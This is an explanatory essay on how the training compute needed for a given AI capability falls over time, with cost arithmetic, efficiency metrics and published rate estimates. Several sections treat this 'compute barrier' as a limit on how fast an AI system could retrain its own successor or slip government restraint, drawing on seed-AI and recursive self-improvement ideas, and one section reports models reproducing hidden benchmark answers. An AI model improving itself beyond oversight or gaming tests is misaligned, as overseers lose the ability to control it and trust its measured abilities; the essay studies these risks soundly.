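# The falling compute cost of AI capabilities and what it means for retraining

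## Why retraining an AI system is costly and visible

Training a leading artificial intelligence (AI) system in 2026 takes roughly 10^25 to 10^27 arithmetic operations, which requires thousands of specialized chips running for months, or hundreds of thousands for the largest runs. This is expensive, and a building full of chips is hard to hide. The term *compute barrier* refers to the cost, time and visibility that large training runs impose on whoever attempts them. Many arguments about AI risk and regulation take this barrier for granted, but the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold a year as researchers find better algorithms and data.

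### The seed AI picture

The oldest account of runaway AI includes hardly any barrier like the cost and visibility of retraining. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could raise its own intelligence. Each improvement would help it find the next, and it would soon be far ahead of any human. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

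Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI" for a program that could set off such a process. The entry *Seed AI* on the forum LessWrong defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code, without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting. The ambition is much older than the term. Yampolskiy (2015), who surveyed the different kinds of self-improving software, calls it a dream of computer scientists since the field began.

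In rough outline, the program reads a piece of its own code, say for searching through possible plans, works out what it is for, writes a better version and restarts. The new version is slightly better at everything that involves planning, including rewriting code, so the next edit is a little easier. If outside programmers of constant skill did the same work, progress would be more or less steady. When each gain speeds up later gains, progress can instead grow like compound interest (if y is ability, then dy/dt = m·y, and y grows as e^(m·t)). It can also stall if each improvement fails to make enough new ones possible, and nobody knew which would happen.

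Computing power was part of the discussion, and Yampolskiy analyzes how it limits self-improvement. But people assumed the edit itself would take only as long as writing some code and restarting a program, which is why they could talk about an intelligence explosion lasting weeks or even hours.

### Why a neural network is different

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their source code contains very little of what makes them capable. The code is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Abilities such as translating French or finding a bug lie in the *weights*, which are numbers the code uses in these calculations. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and each ability is spread over a great many of them. Training sets their values, rather than a programmer. It starts with random weights, then repeats the same steps an enormous number of times: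 it has the model make a prediction, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, a reader complained that he seemed to expect AI to be mostly "written in the code". The reader had a point, and Yudkowsky's later work describes AI differently. *Resources for Chapter 2*, the online supplement to his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the heading "Grown, Not Crafted" and stresses that modern AIs are unlike traditional handcrafted software.

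If a neural network could edit its own source code, it might well make the program run faster, but its weights would stay the same and it would have learned nothing new. If it opened the weights instead, it would find a file of unlabeled numbers, about a terabyte in size for the top openly published models. Researchers can sometimes locate and alter a particular fact or habit in the weights. But nobody can edit them by hand to make the model a much better mathematician, so a large improvement has usually meant training a new model.

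An AI system that does AI research can rewrite the *training* program, and a better training program produces a better model, but only once somebody runs it. In the seed AI picture, a system improves itself inside one computer, whereas improving a neural network this way takes a data center, and each large step has to wait for a training run.

### What a training run consists of

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. (Chip makers quote FLOP *per second*, which is a speed. Training compute is a quantity, like the length of a journey.)

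Most of the knowledge in a language model comes from *pretraining*. The model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each one from those before it. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out and apply the corrections. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP, or about 10^26. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those weights count toward the total.

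Later stages, called *post-training*, turn this text predictor into something useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also set it problems and strengthen whatever led to correct solutions, a method called reinforcement learning. Post-training can start from an existing model, so not every improvement requires a complete new training run. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. The report adds that more computing power for the initial training still helps.

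How much it helps follows a fairly regular pattern. The *pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it falls as a power of training compute:

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the constants A and α to the results of actual runs, and their values depend on the method and the data. If α is 0.15, a reasonable value for language models, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss, L − E, by 29%. Halving it takes about 100 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 100.

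The formula also gives the compute needed to reach a given loss: C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α). Loss is only a stand-in for the abilities people care about, but this relationship is the basic reason for thinking that a given level of ability requires a certain number of FLOP. A better method changes the constants and reduces the compute needed, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

### From operations to chips, power and money

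A number like 10^26 means little until someone converts it into equipment. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second. In a real training run it does less, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% of the rated speed is a fair assumption. The rest is division:

- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
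- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only within limits. The same run needs about 96,000 chips to finish in 30 days and still needs 7,900 to finish in a year. It would take 990 years on a single server with eight chips.

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, the network and cooling. Together, 29,000 chips draw about 40 megawatts around the clock for 100 days, roughly the average draw of 30,000 American homes.

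Renting H100s for the run's 69 million chip-hours would cost about $190 million at the price of completed rentals, which EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts at $2.74 per chip-hour on October 16, 2026. At the median advertised rate in the same article, $3.53, it would cost $245 million. EconoTimes doesn't name the indexes behind these prices, but the lower one fits the longer series that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, where the H100 stood at $2.80 in March 2026. Both totals cover one successful run and exclude salaries, data and earlier experiments.

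| Training compute | H100 chips for 100 days | Power | Rent at $2.74 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | $1.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $19 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | $190 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | $1.9 billion |

The dollar column is the least stable one. In the second half of 2023 the SemiAnalysis index was $6.62 per chip-hour, and at that price the same 10^26 run would have cost $460 million. Newer chips also lower the cost. The B200 has a bit more than twice the H100's rated speed and rented for $3.68 in April 2026, which brings the run down to about $115 million if it too reaches 40% of its rated speed. But prices can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out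 for every type of chip. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used for most AI training.) During such a shortage, a newcomer with $190 million might still not get 29,000 chips. Since rents change for reasons unrelated to algorithms, FLOP are the better unit for tracking how much computation a capability needs.

Retraining is more visible when it takes more chips. The 290 chips in the table's top row fit into 37 servers in one room, but the 29,000 chips two rows down need a large data center and a power supply to match. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers.

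Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion FLOP to produce one token, which is one fifty-trillionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run. Copying the weights requires no training. The compute needed for training therefore limits who can make a capable model, but does little to stop anyone who already has the weights from running it.

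### The argument

From here one can build an argument about how long the barrier will last:

1. Reaching a given capability takes a certain amount of training compute.
2. At the frontier, that amount is costly and conspicuous. Few organizations can afford it, and outsiders have a good chance of noticing.
3. The amount falls over time, at a rate that researchers can measure.
4. AI systems that do AI research may raise that rate.
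5. So the compute barrier gives protection for a limited time, and the time may turn out shorter than past rates suggest.

The barrier protects in two ways. It limits who can train a dangerous model, which matters to a government that wants to find and restrain such projects. It also limits how quickly an AI system could produce its own successor, because even a brilliant idea for a better model takes months of training on thousands of chips to implement.

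Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the argument from the government's side, asking whether states will still be able to restrain AI development if they later want to. The plan he considers would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. In support of premise 3, he cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If that continues, he writes, such governance probably becomes infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. States could try to slow the decline by restricting research. Premise 4 matters here because rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Such a system could also drive algorithmic progress just by running, without a large training run.

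The same premises imply that self-improvement could approach the speed imagined for a seed AI. A network still couldn't rewrite its own weights by hand, but if training a better model took one server and an afternoon instead of 29,000 chips and 100 days, retraining would be nearly as quick and private as editing code. How close that is depends on the numbers behind premises 3 and 4. Putting a number on premise 3 first requires defining "a given capability" as something one can measure in two different models.

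## What it means for the same capability to need less compute

Take an old way of training a model and a new one, and pick a level of ability that both can reach, such as a certain score on a test. The *efficiency gain* is the training compute that the old method needs for that level, divided by what the new method needs:

G = C_old / C_new

If the old method needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the new one 10^25, G is 3. *Effective compute* is the compute a run actually uses, multiplied by the gain of its method over some reference method:

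C_eff = G × C

A 10^25 FLOP run with the new method therefore has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. This figure means little without the reference method, because the same run has a much larger effective compute relative to the methods of 2020 than relative to those of 2025.

### Two readings of one improvement

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the idea in its newsletter with an upward-sloping curve of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so a developer can get the same capability with less compute or more capability with the same compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the reduction in compute an *access effect* and the extra capability a *performance effect*.

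The loss formula gives the size of both. If a method has an efficiency gain of G at every scale, the formula becomes

L = E + A / (G × C)^α

The run of 10^26 FLOP occupies 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. If G = 3 and α = 0.15, a developer who only wants the old loss can now get it with 9,700 chips. A developer who still uses all 29,000 cuts the removable part of the loss by 15%, which would have taken 87,000 chips with the old method.

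Which option developers choose depends on how many chips they can get. A group that could never get 29,000 chips may be able to get 9,700, while a leading company will usually want the better model. So the largest training runs needn't shrink when efficiency improves. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. Over the same period, the compute needed for any fixed result was falling.

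Using a single value of G for runs of every size assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. Some methods help large runs more than small ones, so any value of G for those methods has to be reported with the amount of compute at which it was measured.

### From yearly factors to halving times

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is C_0 / g^t, and it reaches half of C_0 when g^t = 2. Solving for t and converting to months gives the *halving time*:

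T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

| Fall per year (g) | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time | Compute still needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 11% |
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 2.8% |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1% |
| 60× | 1.78 | 2.0 months | 0.03% |

Researchers use all of these units. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a rate of 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, which is roughly 60× per year or a halving time of two months. Halving times can make large disagreements look small. The halving time is 4.6 months at 6× per year and 2.0 months at 60×, but after two years the compute requirements implied by the two rates differ by a factor of 100.

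### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, with about the same amount of compute, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Random guessing gets 25%. With its reasoning set to high, gpt-oss-20b scores about 85%, close to GPT-4's 86.4%.

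That is the performance effect, meaning more capability from the same compute. Converting it into an efficiency gain requires knowing how much compute the methods of 2020 would have needed to score 85%, and nobody trained a GPT-3 that large. Epoch AI estimated this from the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and arrived at an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times per year. Over the five years between the two models, this compounds to a total gain of between 40 and 4,000 times.

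The range is wide, and the method also makes the efficiency gain look smaller than it was. OpenAI's later models had better algorithms and data than GPT-3, so part of the rise attributed to compute came from those improvements. Other differences push the estimate up, because gpt-oss-20b reasons before answering and its developers had five years to learn what MMLU tests.

MMLU also stops being useful for better models. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%, and Understanding AI reports that companies have stopped publishing their scores. GPT-3 would have scored close to zero on a benchmark hard enough for the models of 2026.

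### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability K, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and predicts every score from these three numbers:

score = σ(s × (K − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

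The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues put the capability of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1.77 and that of its successor o1 at 2.28. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, the formula predicts 33% for GPT-4o and 70% for o1.

In practice, the researchers started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models tested on both sets of benchmarks. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so the researchers fixed them with one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, and the public index rescales the results to more readable numbers. Epoch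 AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026.

The fit does not use training compute, so researchers can afterwards compare how much compute different models needed for the same score without having assumed an answer.

The main weakness of ECI is that one number can't describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two models with equal ECI scores may therefore be good at different things, and an efficiency gain measured by ECI is an average over whatever the benchmarks cover. The scores are also estimates with error bars. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method to better justify those error bars, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating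 the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss looks like a more direct measure. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Researchers also call this log-perplexity, since perplexity is its exponential. At a loss of 0.904, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is about 40%, because e^(−0.904) ≈ 0.40.

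Companies used to keep these numbers secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki published the company's curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that perplexity should become a common measure of progress. The curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on the same held-out part of OpenAI's own code (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's curve and comparing the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The values below come from a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

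| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's internal ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5, respectively.

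The order of the four models doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Anthropic's index is built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't comparable to the public ones, according to the entry *Epoch AI* in an online summary of Anthropic's documentation. Ho and colleagues, working from public data a year earlier, found the same order: GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. On their scale the best models improve by about 0.55 a year, so GPT-4o and o1 are almost a year of progress apart.

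This is because loss describes the raw model after pretraining. As Kaplan stresses, it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much loss leaves out. He fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to the loss of the underlying raw model and the release date. At equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, so for this group loss misses roughly half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Closed models may differ.

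The choice of measure can therefore change how fast progress appears to have been in different periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's curve barely changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and is far more capable. After GPT-5.2, the curve gets much steeper. Cotra and Denain find that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The ECI sped up much less, according to 机器之心's account of their analysis.

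Neither company's curve is enough to establish an efficiency gain, because both plot loss against time, and a lower loss may come from a better method or just from a bigger run. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which is needed to distinguish the two.

### Why the two companies' losses can't be compared

机器之心 gives a loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Kaplan's post that each company tests on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Some text, such as code full of repeated patterns, is easier to predict. Claude's lower loss therefore doesn't mean it is three times better at predicting text.

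Even on identical text, the loss per token depends on how a model splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign add up to 200 for both. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.8 per token. The other splits it into 200 tokens, which are longer on average, and has a loss of 1.0, which is 25% higher even though its predictions are just as good.

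Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this problem, and testing every model on the same text removes the other. Ivanov did both for open models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) is a regularly updated benchmark that compares raw models by how well they compress newly published text (predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well). Because the text is new, models are less likely to have seen it already. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run such a test on their raw models or let someone else do it.

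Loss would differ from capability even if every model were tested on the same text. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Loss works best inside a single laboratory, where researchers can train models with two methods on the same data, test them on the same text and count the FLOP each method needs to reach the same loss.

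### Training for the test

Benchmark scores have the opposite problem, because they can rise without much change in general ability. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of general ability, so G = 2. The developer also adds training data that resembles the benchmark, which raises the score as much as tripling the compute would. Anyone who compares scores will measure a gain of 6.

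How much of that gain to discount depends on what the extra data taught. If the data was a large collection of programming problems and the benchmark tests programming, the model is probably a better programmer, and better data counts as a real part of algorithmic efficiency. That gain doesn't extend to law or biology, though. If the model mainly learned the style of the questions, most of the gain disappears outside the test, and if it memorized the answers, there was no gain.

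Memorized answers have become a serious concern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows raw models reproducing complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. It also describes a music-harmony task in which Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, output all four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, although the instructions didn't include them. The paper also discusses earlier work by Lo and Lo, which found that scores on familiar tasks dropped sharply when the requirements or starting code changed slightly.

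One model's lead on a benchmark may only reflect more exposure to the kind of task in the test. One remedy, called train-before-test, is to let every model practice before the comparison. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) builds on this idea. Fair practice material is hard to find, though. The official practice set for MMLU is mostly reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. For reasoning tasks, the choice of practice set can substantially change a model's results.

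If every model's score had been too high by the same amount since 2020, the estimated yearly rate would still be about right. But leakage that gets worse makes new models look more efficient than they are, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a sharp worsening within a single month. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that test-targeted training should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, since models generalize to some extent. That seems fair for past trends based on many benchmarks, but less so for comparing two late-2026 models on one well-known test.

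### Paying at the time of use

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Pachocki's post states that this improves the model's answers without improving its loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The savings in training compute look large. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models were roughly 10 times as efficient on benchmarks of science questions and mathematics problems.

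Reasoning moves some of the compute from training to answering questions. A model with a trillion weights uses two trillion FLOP per token, so an immediate answer of 200 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16, or 50 times as much. Suppose reasoning lets a developer replace a 10^26 FLOP training run with one of 10^25 for a model of the same size. The developer saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses about 2 × 10^16 more on each answer, which cancels the savings after about 4.6 billion answers. A company with a billion users could reach that number within weeks. For a small group with a few thousand hard questions, the extra compute for answers would be tiny compared with the savings in training.

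The amount of reasoning also varies a lot. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, found that gpt-oss-120b, the larger counterpart of gpt-oss-20b, used 21 million tokens on the company's benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 used twice as many, and o4-mini on its high setting used four times as many. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the models were trained to reason at different levels of effort, so one set of weights has several scores for the same training compute. A statement like "this capability takes 10^25 FLOP" is therefore incomplete without a limit on how long the model may reason.

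Total training compute also includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, but companies rarely publish that figure. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend, so nobody outside OpenAI can convert the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 into an efficiency gain.

### Cheaper chips and cheaper answers

Training a model to a fixed level also gets cheaper in dollars when chips improve, even if the method stays the same:

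cost in dollars = FLOP needed / FLOP per dollar

Algorithmic efficiency reduces the FLOP needed to train a model, and better hardware increases the FLOP each dollar buys. Pilz and colleagues give figures for both in image recognition. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. The computation per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, or by a factor of about 4 over that period. The FLOP needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months, a reduction by a factor of 2^(48/9), or about 40, so most of the saving came from algorithms. Multiplying the two factors gives a 160-fold fall in cost, which is reasonably close to the actual fall given that both rates are averages over longer periods.

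A model can need less compute to run without needing less to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion weights but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, while GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b needs only about 2% as much as GPT-3 to produce a token. Developers can also train a smaller model for longer, which takes more training compute to reach the same capability but less compute for each answer.

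Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for using models at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices reflect chip costs and competition between companies as well as efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to isolate efficiency by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3× a year.

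That is close to some estimates for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three well-known figures with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure comes from an Epoch AI estimate of training compute, and the 7½-month figure from Gundlach and colleagues' prices for running models. These two figures measure different things and could easily have differed, so their closeness is weak evidence that either one is right.

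## Estimated rates of decline across the field

In most published estimates, the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 2 and 10 a year. Researchers based these estimates on photographs, Wikipedia articles, collections of benchmarks and programming tasks, yet the central figures are surprisingly close. The uncertainty intervals are very wide, with some running from hardly any progress to a factor of 50 or more a year.

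### Matching AlexNet

The most direct method is to measure how much compute newer methods need to match an old model. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this at OpenAI with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the ImageNet test photographs. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, until each matched that accuracy. They then calculated the FLOP used to train each network by multiplying the FLOP per photograph by the number of photographs in the training set and the number of passes through it.

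GoogLeNet, from 2014, used more compute per pass than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes, so its total compute was 4.3 times lower. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the compute for each, so its total was 44 times lower. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold reduction per year.

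Hernandez and Brown gave no confidence interval, but they showed that their estimate was sensitive to how long AlexNet trained. It made 90 passes through its training data, and the last 28 raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.1%. If its creators had stopped after 62, the measured gain would have been 30×. The rate also varied by task. In translation, a 2017 system matched a 2014 one with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months.

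*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* describes its 44× estimate as probably too low because the count starts with AlexNet. The estimate leaves out any compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods, which might have needed an extremely large amount to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

### Harder targets give faster rates

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published image classifiers and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell, counting only each classifier's first guess. The rate depended on the target accuracy. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, which is roughly AlexNet's level, 6.7 months for 80%, and 0.67 months for 88%.

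A halving time of 0.67 months means a factor of about 250,000 a year, and nobody thinks image recognition improved that fast. The factor is so large because older methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute. An easy target makes progress look too slow, because older methods can reach it with only a bit more compute than newer ones.

The main estimate comes from one curve fitted to all the results in a dataset of 124 classifiers, so it does not require choosing a target accuracy. The curve relates accuracy to training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. The year stands in for the quality of the methods. If a 2016 model beats a 2014 model that had the same compute and images, the curve attributes the difference to two years of better methods.

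One year of progress was worth about as much as 2.5 times more compute, so the compute needed for the same performance halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate was longer, at 16 months, partly because AlexNet's performance is easy to match. They also suspected that their copy of AlexNet had better starting weights than the original, which would make the old method look more efficient than it was.

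### A scaling law with the date in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to text. They collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. They needed each model's publication date, number of weights, amount of training text, and perplexity on one of three standard test texts, and had all four for 231 models. The models date from 2012 to 2023.

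Their starting point is a formula for the loss that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is again the loss that no amount of compute can remove. A / N^α is the extra loss from using a limited number of weights, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, this formula is a more detailed version of the one with a single compute term.

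Nothing in it depends on the date yet. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make every weight and every token count for more each year, at constant rates n and d:

N_eff = N × e^(n·t)  and  D_eff = D × e^(d·t)

Here t is the number of years since some reference date. A model with a billion weights then performs like an older one with somewhat more than a billion. Putting these effective quantities into the formula gives

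L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α·n·t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β·d·t)

The new factors shrink both terms a little every year, even if N and D stay the same. The researchers fitted the constants to the 231 results, setting E to zero because their data was too noisy to estimate it and giving each test text its own A and B. They found α = 0.068 and β = 0.040. The first term shrinks at a rate of α·n = 0.004 a year and the second at β·d = 0.036.

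From these four numbers the rate follows in a few steps:

- n = 0.004 / 0.068 ≈ 0.06 a year for weights
- d = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 a year for text
- Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to 0.96
- e^0.96 ≈ 2.6, so the compute needed falls 2.6× a year
- 12 × ln 2 / 0.96 ≈ 8.7 months per halving

The paper's own figure is a median over many refits of the data, 8.4 months.

The estimate of 2.6 is one very small number divided by another, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. The text term shrinks by only about 3.5% a year at fixed D. But with β at 0.04, extra text reduces the term so little that getting the same reduction from more data would take 2.5 times as much text.

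In their first version, Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time. Their NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a decline of 1.5× to 64× a year. The narrower range is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, gives 2× to 6× a year, which is almost exactly what 4.5 to 14.3 months works out to.

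The estimate of the total is more reliable than its split between weights and text. Neither yearly term alone differs significantly from zero. When the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data, one term tended to rise whenever the other fell, and the sum stayed positive in nearly every case. They also tried about 90 variants of the formula, and the ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a still wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. When they split the data at different years, progress was somewhat faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they didn't consider this good evidence of an acceleration.

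The estimated rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies a gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100× in small training runs and concluded that much of the rest depends on scale.

### Two estimates from 2025

Predicting Wikipedia articles is a long way from what people want AI models for. In their *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025, Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with the capability scores that underlie the ECI. They assumed that a model's capability K rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute C:

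K = a × ln C + b

The slope a is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same K with e^(Δb/a) times less compute.

To find a, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same algorithms and data. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough public information. The average slope was 0.168, which they used to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

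The three model families give different estimates. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 implies 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 implies 20×. A lower slope means extra compute seems to improve performance less, so better methods have to account for more of the progress, and the exponential magnifies the difference. The researchers didn't know why Llama 3.1 was so different and saw no good reason to exclude it. Their overall range is 1× to 50×.

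They also tried several other ways of getting a rate out of the same data:

- Following the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9× a year (3× to 40×).
- Including distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, gives 5×.
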